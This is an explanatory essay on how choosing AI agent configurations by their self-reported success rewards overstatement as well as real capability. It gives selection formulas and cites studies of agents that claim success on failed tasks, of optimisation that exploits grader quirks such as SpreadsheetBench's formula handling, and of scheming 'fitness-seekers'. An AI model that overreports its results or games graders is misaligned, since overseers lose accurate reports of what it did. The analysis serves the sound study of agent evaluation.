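# When selecting AI agents on reported success favors overstatement over capability

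## What is being selected, and on what evidence

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that lets it act. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results, and continues until it stops and reports what it did. Developers usually try many versions, compare how well each appears to do, and keep the best, sometimes using a program to automate the process. When nobody can grade the work independently, the comparison relies on the agents' own reports. A version may then come out ahead because it completes more tasks or because it reports failed tasks as complete, and anyone who sees only the reports will reward both equally.

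### Configurations and selectors

A developer keeps or drops a whole agent configuration, meaning a model together with its prompt, tools, memory and surrounding program. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need not change. *StarHarness* (2026), a system for fitting agents to company software, keeps the weights fixed and searches over prompts, tools, subagents and execution rules. Its users can test and revert each edit like any other code change.

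There is some evidence that the parts belong together. In *CHART* (2026), a study of search agents, researchers found the best prompt for each of three versions of a model at different stages of training, and then swapped the prompts around. The untrained version's score fell to 0.316 under a prompt that suited a trained one, because the prompt pushed for parallel work that the untrained model could not yet carry out. (The trained versions scored nearly the same under any of the prompts, so the parts do not always depend on each other this much.)

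The selector is the person or program that decides which configurations stay. A program can select using very simple rules. The *CHART* search keeps the five best prompts, generates five variants of each, ranks everything it has tried so far and repeats the process with the new top five. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a search that makes three proposals a round for eight rounds and keeps the current configuration unless a proposal beats it. *HarnessFlow* (2026) allows fifteen attempts per search and scores every candidate five times on each validation task. Other searches use more information about earlier candidates. Meta-Harness, a method that *HERO* (2026) describes and tests, gives a coding agent their source code, execution records and scores. All of these programs rank candidates by their scores on benchmark tasks, for which someone has prepared a way to grade the result.

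Such grading is harder to get outside the laboratory. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in use or on trial. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, so they were choosing among configurations in the sense used here. Fifteen had no benchmark and compared versions by running them side by side on live work, listening to users and watching for problems. Coding agents were easier to grade, because developers could check whether the code compiled and passed its tests. Mistakes by an AI agent used in insurance showed up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages from their 2025 interviews and survey as fixed rates, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also found practitioners relying mainly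 on intuition, user feedback and expert opinion.

Human judgment can be a very good check on an agent's work, but how good depends on what the person looks at. An expert can open the finished work and check it, but a busy one who reads the agent's closing summary instead is mostly relying on the agent's own report.

### Two ways of deciding what to remember

Selection also happens inside a single running agent if the agent has a memory. Each stored lesson changes the configuration used for the next task, and something has to decide which lessons to store. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because a deployed agent receives no reward and faces no hidden test, so it has no outside signal of whether it succeeded.

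One option is to let the agent judge its own success. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds a memory this way. After each task, the model that did the work receives the request, the record of actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system then extracts up to three strategies worth repeating from a supposed success, or up to three warnings from a supposed failure. It adds them all to the memory and later puts the ones from the most similar past task into the agent's instructions. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which also uses this method, states that the judgment draws only on the visible request and record. Because ReasoningBank uses every attempt, it selects only by labeling them, so a failed attempt that the model labels a success goes into memory as something to imitate.

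On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the memory raised the success rate of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, even though the judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks where Ouyang and colleagues checked it. When they simulated judges of varying accuracy, results were similar anywhere between 70% and 90%. Perfect labels did best, but not by a large margin.

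The simulation flipped labels at random, but a model's mistakes about its own work are probably not random. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that self-graded memory helps when answers that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when they aren't. A model tends to grade a wrong answer highly for the same reason it gave that answer. In their experiment on writing database queries, an agent with self-graded memory still did slightly better than one with no memory (54.0% against 52.4%). Lowering the grades of memories that independent evidence flagged as suspect raised the score to 56.9%, so inflated grades had removed much of the memory's benefit, but not all of it.

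*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, that takes the opposite approach. The service stores the reported outcome of an attempt separately from the evidence for it, and sorts that evidence into three levels: none, the agent's own report, and independent verification by a tool, an authorized person or an outside system such as a test suite. An agent cannot raise the evidence level of its own report, because the service sets the level from the identity of whoever submits the verification. Only independently verified successes can support a new Skill, a written procedure that other agents can look up and follow. Failed attempts may contribute warnings but not steps. If two verifications of the same attempt conflict, the service will not automatically admit a Skill from it. After admission, a Skill moves up or down the search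 results only when an independent check has confirmed how an attempt using it turned out.

Chalef and colleagues, who work for the company, report that Skills from a strong model's verified successes raised the pass rates of three weaker models in all 26 comparisons they ran, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that verified lessons help on repeated tasks, but it doesn't show how much the verification itself contributed, because no comparison group learned from unverified reports. Requiring verified success also limits where Skills can help. On simulated banking tasks that the strong model never solved, pass rates rose by only 0.6 points, because there was no verified success to write a Skill from. The requirement is also only as reliable as the verifier, since Zep authenticates the sender of a verification but does not establish that the verification is true.

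Other designs fall between these two or go beyond them. Asgari and colleagues have the agent's own model write its judges in advance, then freeze the judges and let them read the resulting records as well as the transcript. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each lesson on further cases before storing it, even after a confirmed success, because a lesson that helped on one task can do damage on similar tasks.

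### Whatever gets a configuration kept

In all of these arrangements, selection spreads whatever causes a configuration to be kept. The selector's intentions matter only insofar as they shape that cause. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied this principle to AI development in general and listed deception among the traits that might help a system propagate, along with the ordinary qualities that make people want a product.

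In December 2025, AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris stated the principle more exactly in what they call the behavioral selection model. The model describes an AI in terms of "cognitive patterns", pieces of its internal workings that drive its actions. To apply the model, one draws a graph of what a pattern's actions cause during training, including the possible outcome that the pattern goes on to influence the AI's behavior once the AI is in use. The patterns to expect in the finished system are those whose actions do most to bring about that influence.

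When somebody selects an agent based on its reports, completing a task leads to a report of success, which makes them more likely to keep the agent. A false report of success has the same effect without the agent completing the task.

Different motives can produce the same behavior under selection. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 Redwood Research essay in which Mallen returns to the model, distinguishes three central families. Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or something close to it, such as a high score. Schemers want to be selected because of what they could do afterwards. A kludge is a collection of narrower habits that together happen to score well, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases or telling users what they like to hear. Mallen's later clarification of the model stresses that these differences matter a great deal for what an AI does after deployment, even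 when the three were indistinguishable beforehand. But working out which configuration a selector keeps does not require knowing the agent's motive, since a habit of ending every job with "done" is enough to raise its reported success.

Mallen acknowledges that the model is incomplete. It leaves out reflection, though an AI that reflects on its own motives may end up with different ones, and Mallen allows that this might be the dominant influence. The model also leaves out many of the concrete ways a motive can arise, and what happens once agents are in use, when better memory and communication could let habits develop and spread among them in something like cultural evolution.

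The model identifies the behavior that selection favors most, but a developer choosing among configurations can select only from the candidates available. If there are fifteen and all of them report honestly, the developer will not get one that reports falsely in that round, however strongly selection favors false reports.

### Overstatement, luck and error

Overstatement, or overclaiming, means reporting more success than the agent achieved, whatever the reason. The cause might be something like deceit, or it might be a prompt that demands an upbeat summary. Asadolahi and colleagues measure nearly the same thing as leniency, the probability that a model grades its own answer as correct when the answer is wrong. This probability was between 31% and 54% in the three models they tested.

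Take two agents with ten tasks each. The first completes six and reports six. The second completes four and reports seven.

Write *p* for an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it truly completes: 0.6 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second. Write *s* for its false-claim rate, the share of its failures that it reports as successes. The first agent failed four tasks and claimed none of them, so its *s* is 0. The second failed six and claimed three, so its *s* is 0.5. Reported success *R* is then

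*R* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*,

which gives 0.6 for the first agent and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the second. A selector who goes by *R* keeps the second agent, and gets two fewer finished tasks in every ten. The second agent had some room to spare, too. Its reported success overtakes the first agent's as soon as *s* exceeds one third, so the third false claim already decides the matter.

Bad luck is different because it changes the result without making the report inaccurate. An agent that completes 60% of such tasks in the long run will finish four or fewer out of a particular ten about one time in six. If it finishes four and reports four, it was unlucky, but its report is accurate. Good luck can mislead too. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews work on accidental successes that enter an agent's memory as though skill had produced them. More runs reduce the effect of luck, which is one reason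 to score each candidate several times, but they would not correct the second agent's reports, which would only settle more firmly around 0.7.

Honest error is harder to separate, since an agent that sincerely misreads its own result can also make a false claim. The selector credits that claim like any other, and it counts toward *s*. But plain error runs in both directions. Suppose an agent misjudges its result with probability *e*, whether it succeeded or failed. It will report success at a rate of *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which differs from the truth by *e*(1 − 2*p*). Even-handed mistakes therefore overstate the success of an agent that usually fails and understate that of one that usually succeeds. They cannot account for the second agent in the example. With *p* at 0.4, even an agent that got every verdict backwards would report only 0.6 on average, so to reach 0.7 its mistakes have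 to lean toward success. The formula for *R* describes the purely one-sided case, in which an agent reports success for all of its real successes and some of its failures.

The verification rate *v* is the probability that the selector checks a claim of success against what happened. The penalty *k* is the number of points an agent loses when a check finds its claim false, on a scale where a credited success earns 1 and an admitted failure earns 0. If the selector checks nothing, the second agent wins by seven points to six. If the selector checks every claim accurately but only refuses credit for the false ones (*v* = 1, *k* = 0), the second agent loses by four points to six. Raising the penalty to 1 reduces its score to one point.

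Most real selectors check some claims and accept others unchecked. Their candidates differ both in what they can do and in how freely they claim to have done it. When such a selector keeps the candidates with the best reports, which of these two traits grows more? How much checking, and how heavy a penalty, does it take to change the answer?

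## How selection divides its effect between capability and overstatement

Take first a selector who checks nothing and simply keeps the candidates with the best reports. To work out which trait gains more, suppose that each candidate's reported score is a sum of three parts:

*r* = *c* + *m* + *e*.

Capability, *c*, is the score the configuration would average over many evaluations if it always reported accurately. Overstatement, *m*, is the number of points its reporting habits add on average. Luck, *e*, changes from one evaluation to the next and is unrelated to the other two. (Earlier, *e* stood for a probability of error.) If a configuration completes 50% of its tasks in the long run, its reporting habits add 12 points, and bad luck lowers the result by 3, its reported score is 50 + 12 − 3 = 59.

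Treating the score as a sum makes the model simple enough to solve exactly, but it ignores two facts. An agent that completes more tasks has fewer failures to misreport, so the effect of overstatement on *R* depends on capability, and no agent can report more than 100% success. The simplification is tolerable while the candidates are fairly similar and none is close to 100%.

### Two formulas

The thing to solve for is the response to selection: a trait's average among the retained candidates minus its average among all of them. Evolutionary biology has a general expression for this. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it around 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a short derivation. The change in the average of any trait *z* from one group to the next is

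Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

In the first term, *w* is fitness, which is how much each member of the first group contributes to the second, scaled so that the average is 1. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The second term averages any changes in the trait between parent and offspring. It is zero here because the selector keeps configurations exactly as they are. Inheritance with changes becomes relevant when selection is repeated over several rounds.

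If the selector keeps the top tenth, each retained candidate has a *w* of 10 and each discarded one has a *w* of 0. The covariance of *w* with capability then equals the average capability of the retained candidates minus the average capability of all candidates. So the Price equation is true by definition, and some critics call it empty for that reason. They compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation defines selection for any kind of population, biological or not, but predicting the size of the response takes further assumptions.

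Assuming the traits follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities at once, average capability rises in a straight line with reported score. Each extra reported point corresponds to an average of Cov(*c*, *r*)/σr² more points of capability, where σr is the standard deviation of the reported scores. If the retained candidates' average report is *i* standard deviations above the average for the whole pool, their reports are *i*σr points higher on average, so their average capability is *i* Cov(*c*, *r*)/σr points higher.

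It remains to work out the covariance. Since *r* is a sum, capability's covariance with *r* is its covariance with each of the three parts. With itself, that is the variance σc². With overstatement it is σcm, and with luck it is zero. The same steps work for overstatement, so

change in *c* = *i*(σc² + σcm)/σr

change in *m* = *i*(σm² + σcm)/σr.

Luck also contributes *i*σe²/σr to the reported gain, and the variance of the reports is σr² = σc² + σm² + 2σcm + σe².

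Plant and animal breeders have long used similar mathematics. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) gives the general form: the expected gain in any trait is the selection intensity times the trait's covariance with the score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Breeders measure several traits separately and weight them so that the total is as close as possible to what they want. Someone who selects agents by their reports sees only one number, in which overstatement already has the same weight as capability, and can't subtract the overstatement without a separate measure of it.

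For a single trait, the formula reduces to the breeder's equation, which *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa* credits to Lush. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives the gain from one cycle of breeding as *h*²*i*σp, where σp is the standard deviation of the observed trait and *h*² is heritability, the share of the observed variance that comes from genetic differences a breeder can use. When capability and overstatement are independent, capability's share of the variance in reports, σc²/σr², takes the place of heritability. Selecting high reports then partly selects generous reporting, just as picking tall plants from a field with patchy soil partly picks good soil.

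### How strict the selector is

Breeders call *i* the selection intensity. For normally distributed scores in a large pool, it depends only on the fraction kept. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by that fraction. Keeping the top tenth puts the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.1755, so *i* is 1.755. It is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. In a small pool, *i* is the average expected score of those kept, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The best of fifteen is expected to score about 1.74, so a fifteen-attempt search like HarnessFlow selects about as strictly as keeping the top tenth of a large pool.

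Because *i* is a factor in both formulas, stricter selection increases both responses by the same proportion. A developer therefore cannot fix overstatement by generating more candidates and selecting more strictly, because the retained group would gain more capability and more overstatement in the same ratio. This result depends on the normal distribution. If overstatement has much heavier tails than capability, meaning that extreme values are much more common, stricter selection can increase overstatement more than capability.

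### The more variable trait gains more

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation among candidates is 4 points for capability, 8 for overstatement, and 4 for luck. Suppose also that capability and overstatement are independent, so σcm is zero. The variance of the reports is then 16 + 64 + 16 = 96, which makes σr about 9.8 points.

The top tenth of configurations by reported success average 17.2 points (1.755 × 9.8) above the whole group. Of that, 2.9 points are capability, meaning better performance at the actual work, 11.5 are overstatement and 2.9 are luck.

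Swapping the first two numbers gives capability a standard deviation of 8 and overstatement a standard deviation of 4. The average report again rises by 17.2 points, but now 11.5 of them come from capability and 2.9 from overstatement. Selecting on reports works rather well in this second pool, even though its agents may also misreport freely.

When traits are independent, selection has a larger effect on the one that varies more among the candidates. Measured in points, each trait's response is proportional to its variance. Overstatement has four times the variance of capability here, so it rises by four times as many points. Measured in each trait's own standard deviations, the response is proportional to the standard deviation, so overstatement rises twice as much as capability. In the first pool, overstatement rises by 1.43 standard deviations and capability by 0.72.

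*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains a version of this result for language models optimized against a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's outputs. In the simplest case, the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the effect of optimization splits between the two in proportion to their variances. Overstatement adds to reported success in the same way that noise adds to the reward model's score. Unlike luck, it belongs to the configuration, so it will persist in the next evaluation.

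The two pools in the example produce identical distributions of reports and the same apparent gain from selection, so the selector can't tell from the reports which pool it has. It could tell by checking the true performance of a sample of candidates from across the range of reports, because one extra reported point goes with a sixth of a point of capability in the first pool and two thirds of a point in the second.

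### Why the average level of overstatement drops out

Neither formula contains the average of *m*. Suppose every candidate in a pool exaggerates by exactly 30 points. The reports would badly mislead anyone deciding whether an agent was ready for customers, but the candidates would rank in the same order as with honest reports, so the selector would keep the same ones. A pool where most candidates are honest and a few exaggerate by 20 points has a much lower average but is more dangerous to select from, because the exaggeration can change the order.

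Personnel psychologists face this problem when job applicants fake their answers on personality tests. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) points out that faking would not interfere with comparing people if everybody shifted their score by the same amount and the scale had no upper limit. In practice, some people fake more than others, which changes their rank order and therefore who is hired. The paper cites an estimate that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good qualities, and a study that retested applicants anonymously and found that 30% to 50% had significantly raised their scores when a job was at stake.

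Job interviews illustrate even better how little we can learn from the average. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* cites research in which more than 90% of applicants admitted lying at least once in an interview. Lying that common could in principle leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. It becomes a problem for employers because some applicants lie much more than others, and those who lie most may end up at the top.

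A high average level of overstatement is harmless to the ranking of agents only while their reported success rates stay far enough below 100% to differ. If a shared habit of exaggeration pushes most candidates close to that limit, their scores bunch together and hide the differences in capability.

To decide whether to select agents on their reports, a developer needs to compare how much overstatement varies between candidates with how much capability varies. An average, such as "our agents overstate by 10 points", doesn't help much. Both kinds of variation depend on the pool. If the candidates differ only in their instructions for the closing summary, their reporting will vary a lot and their capability hardly at all, so selecting on reports can do little except pick the most flattering summary. If they share a reporting format and differ in their tools, capability probably varies more than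 overstatement, although a tool could also affect how an agent reports.

### When capability and overstatement are related

If capability and overstatement are independent, selection always raises capability, however slowly, because σc² is positive. The simple noise model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leads to the same conclusion, but in that paper's experiments the true score did not keep rising with the reward model's score. Either the noise had a different distribution or some other mechanism was at work. In the additive model with normal traits, capability can fall only if it is negatively correlated with overstatement.

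Write ρ for the correlation between the two traits, so that σcm = ρσcσm. Capability falls when σc² + ρσcσm is below zero, which happens when

ρ < −σc/σm.

In the first pool, that threshold is −4/8, or −0.5. Suppose the correlation there is −0.6. A candidate with one extra point of capability then has, on average, 1.2 points less overstatement, so its report is 0.2 points lower. Because more capable agents tend to have slightly lower reports, keeping the tenth of candidates with the highest reports lowers average capability by about 0.7 points while raising the average report by 13.3.

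The correlation can cross the threshold only when overstatement varies more than capability, because a correlation can't go below −1. When capability varies more, a strong enough negative correlation makes overstatement fall instead. With the standard deviations swapped and the correlation still at −0.6, overstatement falls by 0.7 points and capability rises by 10.4.

| SD of capability | SD of overstatement | Correlation | Reported gain | Capability | Overstatement | Luck |
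|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 17.2 | +2.9 | +11.5 | +2.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 17.2 | +11.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.6 | 13.3 | −0.7 | +10.4 | +3.7 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.6 | 13.3 | +10.4 | −0.7 | +3.7 |
| 4 | 8 | +0.6 | 20.3 | +5.3 | +12.6 | +2.4 |

(All the figures are in points, for a selector who keeps the top tenth. "SD" is the standard deviation, luck has an SD of 4 throughout, and rounding makes some rows add up slightly wrong.)

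The correlation can determine whether the less variable trait rises or falls, but it can't make that trait gain more than the other. The covariance adds the same amount to both numerators, so the difference between the two responses in points always has the same sign as σm² − σc². The ranking is the same when the responses are measured in standard deviations, for any correlation below +1.

Capability and overstatement could be correlated in either direction. An instruction to run the tests before reporting could make an agent finish more tasks and make fewer false claims, so a pool in which only some candidates have that instruction would show a negative correlation. An instruction not to stop until the job is done might lead an agent to complete more tasks but also to claim success on more of the tasks it fails, which would make the correlation positive. A developer would have to measure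 which effect dominates in a given pool.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove closely related results in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the measure as a goal plus a discrepancy, both normal and possibly correlated. As the selection cutoff rises without limit, the goal rises in proportion to it. The constant of proportionality is the goal's variance plus its covariance with the discrepancy, divided by the measure's variance, which is the slope used in the derivation above. They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that this slope is positive. They also treat a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, in which the goal sinks toward its minimum.

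Majka and El-Mhamdi report that a positive covariance lowers the expected value of the goal, whereas in the table capability gains more at a correlation of +0.6 than at zero. The results differ because their analysis fixes the cutoff score, while the selector here fixes the fraction of agents kept. A positive correlation spreads the reports out, so the top tenth lies further from the average and gains more of both capability and overstatement. But when capability varies more than overstatement, the correlation does reduce capability's share of the reported gain, from 67% to 62% in the second pool.

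They use "benign" for a situation in which the goal keeps rising as the cutoff rises, while the correlation between measure and goal among the candidates above the cutoff goes to zero. The correlation falls well before the limit. In the first pool, the correlation between reported score and capability is 0.41 among all the candidates but 0.18 among the top tenth. A selector who narrows the field using reports and then chooses the winner using the same reports relies on much weaker evidence in the second step.

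### Small differences, measured with graders

The formulas suggest that when candidates differ very little, a selector will mostly select for luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on a large scale. Its scores came from graders and did not depend on the agents' reports of their own success, so the study tests the argument about variance but has no direct bearing on overclaiming.

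Zeng and colleagues studied seven methods for improving an agent without changing its model's weights. In most of these methods, a model writes new prompts, instructions or program code, and the method keeps the versions that score higher. ReasoningBank, the self-judging memory described earlier, is an exception because it keeps everything. They ran the methods 1,030 independent times across six models and four benchmarks, and tested the results repeatedly. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an unchanged agent's score typically varied between tests with a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4 points, close to the 4 points assumed for luck in the example.

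Zeng and colleagues first tested whether the candidates differed in quality. A model wrote 100 "skills", short sets of written instructions, and an agent used each one to attempt ten new tasks, 16 times per task. Average success ranged from 41.9% with the worst skill to 57.5% with the best. Luck could account for much of that range, since each average rests on only 160 attempts, so they also simulated pools in which all 100 skills were equally good. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8% in the real pool and 58.4% in the simulated ones. Some of the skills therefore really were better than others, by a few percentage points.

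The usual selection methods could not identify the better skills. In a second pool of 100 skills, Zeng and colleagues gave selectors one or two attempts per skill on each task and used the remaining attempts to establish which skills were better. A selector using one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. The selection rules of two published methods, using two attempts, did so 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%.

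The correlation between the ranking by a single result and the ranking by quality was 0.054. In the additive model, a trait's response in standard deviations is *i* times its correlation with the score, so keeping the top tenth would improve quality by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate is rough because a single pass or fail is far from normally distributed, but it suggests how little selection can improve quality with evidence this weak.

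Selection can appear to improve agents that have barely improved or have got worse. Zeng and colleagues took every version produced in eight runs of each of two methods, on two models, and retested it eight times per task. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores the methods used for selection, but on retesting, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from repeatedly selecting versions that had scored well by luck.

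People who choose between methods face the same difficulty. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, someone who ran each of four methods once and picked the one with the highest score would choose the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Zeng and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 3.4-point difference on that benchmark would take about 23 runs of each method.

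Independent work also supports the finding that good candidates exist but are not selected. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked agents that rewrote their own memories and skills while working on simulated trading tasks. The agents generated candidate updates that would have brought substantial gains on new cases, but the updates they selected consistently did worse. Lin and colleagues identify evaluating candidates as the main bottleneck. Their result is useful because it comes from a very different kind of task, while Zeng and colleagues' evidence about individual candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench.

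Repeated testing reduces the effect of luck on selection. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per task at each selection step instead of relying on one, the average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored very high by chance, and the search stalled because later candidates could not beat that score.

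But repeated testing would not remove overstatement. Averaging 16 evaluations divides the variance of luck by 16. In the first pool of the example, this would nearly eliminate luck's contribution to the apparent gain, while raising capability's from 2.9 points to 3.1 and overstatement's from 11.5 to 12.5. Overstatement's share of the apparent gain would rise from 67% to 79%.

### Large gains from one sentence

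Some methods for improving agents have large reported gains, of 10 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones, on twelve benchmarks, and found that most came from quirks in the grading. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read cells without recalculating their formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. An agent could gain about 30 points by writing the computed number into the cell instead. In another benchmark, of multiple-choice mathematics questions, 85 questions included the option that one of the other answers was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this option was the right answer in all 85.

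Zeng and colleagues tested how much of the gains such quirks could explain by adding one sentence to the unimproved agent's instructions, such as a rule to write values and never formulas. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, that sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they then fixed the grading quirks they had found and rescored the same improved agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

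Zeng and colleagues wrote each sentence after reading the improved instructions, so the one-sentence test shows that a single sentence is enough to produce most of the gain. The rest of the instructions may still contain something useful. Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require looking things up, improvements of 5 to 8 points survived the repair because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite the agent's program gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, mainly by correcting a setting that had limited the agent's memory to its last two steps. That change was easy to select because it helped on most tasks at once. Even a noisy selector finds a large increase in score, whether or not the agent's work has improved.

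SpreadsheetBench provides the most direct comparison, because writing values instead of formulas raised scores by different amounts before and after the grader was repaired. Under the original grader, this habit was worth about 30 points, and it appeared in all eight runs of one method with a small model. Under the repaired grader, it was still worth about 6 points because the recalculation software could not handle some formulas. With 39 tasks for comparing candidates, 6 points is two or three tasks, about as much as scores vary by chance. Only 2 of the 12 agents that Zeng and colleagues produced under the repaired grader kept the habit, although half of the 12 had it written in their instructions.

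If the scores had been self-reports, a habit of claiming success on failed tasks could have had the same kind of effect as the grading quirks did here. It would raise an agent's score on every task it failed, which for a weak agent is most of them, while a real improvement often helps on only a few. This suggests that overstatement may vary more than capability in many pools, though that is an inference from the model and was not measured in this study.

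## Claimed success rates, task difficulty and measured differences between agents

Agents can misreport only the tasks they have failed. The additive model left this out, but the formula *R* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* includes it. The selector still checks nothing and keeps the agents with the highest *R*.

### How much each trait moves the report

If an agent completes 30 out of 100 tasks and claims success on half of its failures, it reports 65 successes, 35 of them false. If it learns to complete ten more tasks, the number of successes it reports rises by only five, because it was already claiming success on half of those tasks. If its false-claim rate rises from 50% to 60% instead, the number rises by seven.

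In general, one extra point of *p* adds 1 − *s* points to the reported success rate, and one extra point of *s* adds 1 − *p*. For this agent, a point of *s* adds as much as 1.4 points of *p*. For an agent that has the same false-claim rate but completes 90% of its tasks, a point of *s* adds only a fifth as much as a point of *p*, because the agent has few failures to misreport.

Which trait grows more under selection also depends on how much each one varies. Suppose that *p* and *s* are independent among the candidates, with standard deviations σp and σs. The covariance of *p* with *R* is then (1 − *s*)σp², and the covariance of *s* with *R* is (1 − *p*)σs², where *p* and *s* now stand for the averages in the pool. The same steps as in the additive model give the responses in standard deviations:

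response of *p* = *i*(1 − *s*)σp/σR

response of *s* = *i*(1 − *p*)σs/σR,

where σR is the standard deviation of *R*. Overstatement therefore grows more than capability when

(1 − *p*)σs > (1 − *s*)σp.

The average level of overstatement matters here, although it dropped out of the additive model. When every agent in the pool reports most of its failures as successes, 1 − *s* is small, so real differences in capability barely affect the reported success rates.

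Suppose the average false-claim rate is 0.5, σp is 0.1 and σs is 0.2. If the average success rate is 0.3, the two sides of the inequality are 0.14 and 0.05, so overstatement grows almost three times as much as capability. If the average success rate is 0.9, they are 0.02 and 0.05, and capability leads. The lead changes hands at a success rate of 0.75. (These formulas assume that each trait rises in a straight line with the report, which is a poor assumption near the limits. An average success rate of 0.9 can't rise by more than 0.1, so in the second case the inequality is a guide to which trait leads and not to how far either will move.)

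The condition for selection to reduce capability changes in the same way. Capability falls when the correlation between *p* and *s* is below roughly −(1 − *s*)σp/[(1 − *p*)σs], which is −0.36 in the first case and −2.5 in the second. Because a correlation can't be lower than −1, selection can't reduce capability in the second case.

### Agents that claim almost everything

As *s* approaches 1, the weight on *p* approaches zero. An agent that claims success on every failure reports 100% whether it completes 90% of its tasks or none, so its report reveals nothing about its capability. If all the candidates do this, the selector is choosing at random. If only one does, an honest agent has to complete every task to match it.

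Some agents come close to this limit. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered web tasks to make them harder. Browser agents end a run with a "completion" action, which a system could easily take as a report of success. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended 99% to 100% of the altered runs this way, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed, so the worst of the four succeeded only about 15% of the time. Two other models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, used the completion action in only about 65% of runs. More than half of those runs had failed, but both models still had success rates above 25%. Selecting agents by how often they used the completion action would therefore have favored the agent with the 15% success rate over these two models.

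In some of these runs, the cause may have been an honest mistake. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message from the network, and finished without checking the order status.

An agent's surrounding program can produce the same result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined four agent designs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, and two of them report success every time they finish.

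### Harder tasks

Harder tasks lower *p*, so agents have more failures to misreport. If nothing else changed, a developer who moved the same candidates from easy tasks to hard ones would select more for overstatement and less for capability. But the false-claim rate can also change with difficulty.

Advani examined failed AppWorld runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure, including only the two agent designs that sometimes report failure. The agents claimed success in 88.2% of these runs on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success stopped earlier than those that admitted failure, after an average of 23 calls to the apps compared with 37. On the hardest tasks, they made more calls, 51 compared with 34.

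Reported success is more sensitive to capability when the false-claim rate is lower. From the easiest to the hardest AppWorld tasks, the share of failures that agents admit, 1 − *s*, rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.12 to 0.30. The share of tasks they fail, 1 − *p*, would have to grow by the same factor, for example from 20% to 50%, to keep the balance between capability and overstatement unchanged. Harder tasks therefore shift the balance toward overstatement only if the failure rate grows by a larger factor than the share of failures admitted. The comparison used old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the exact rates may be a poor guide to current agents.

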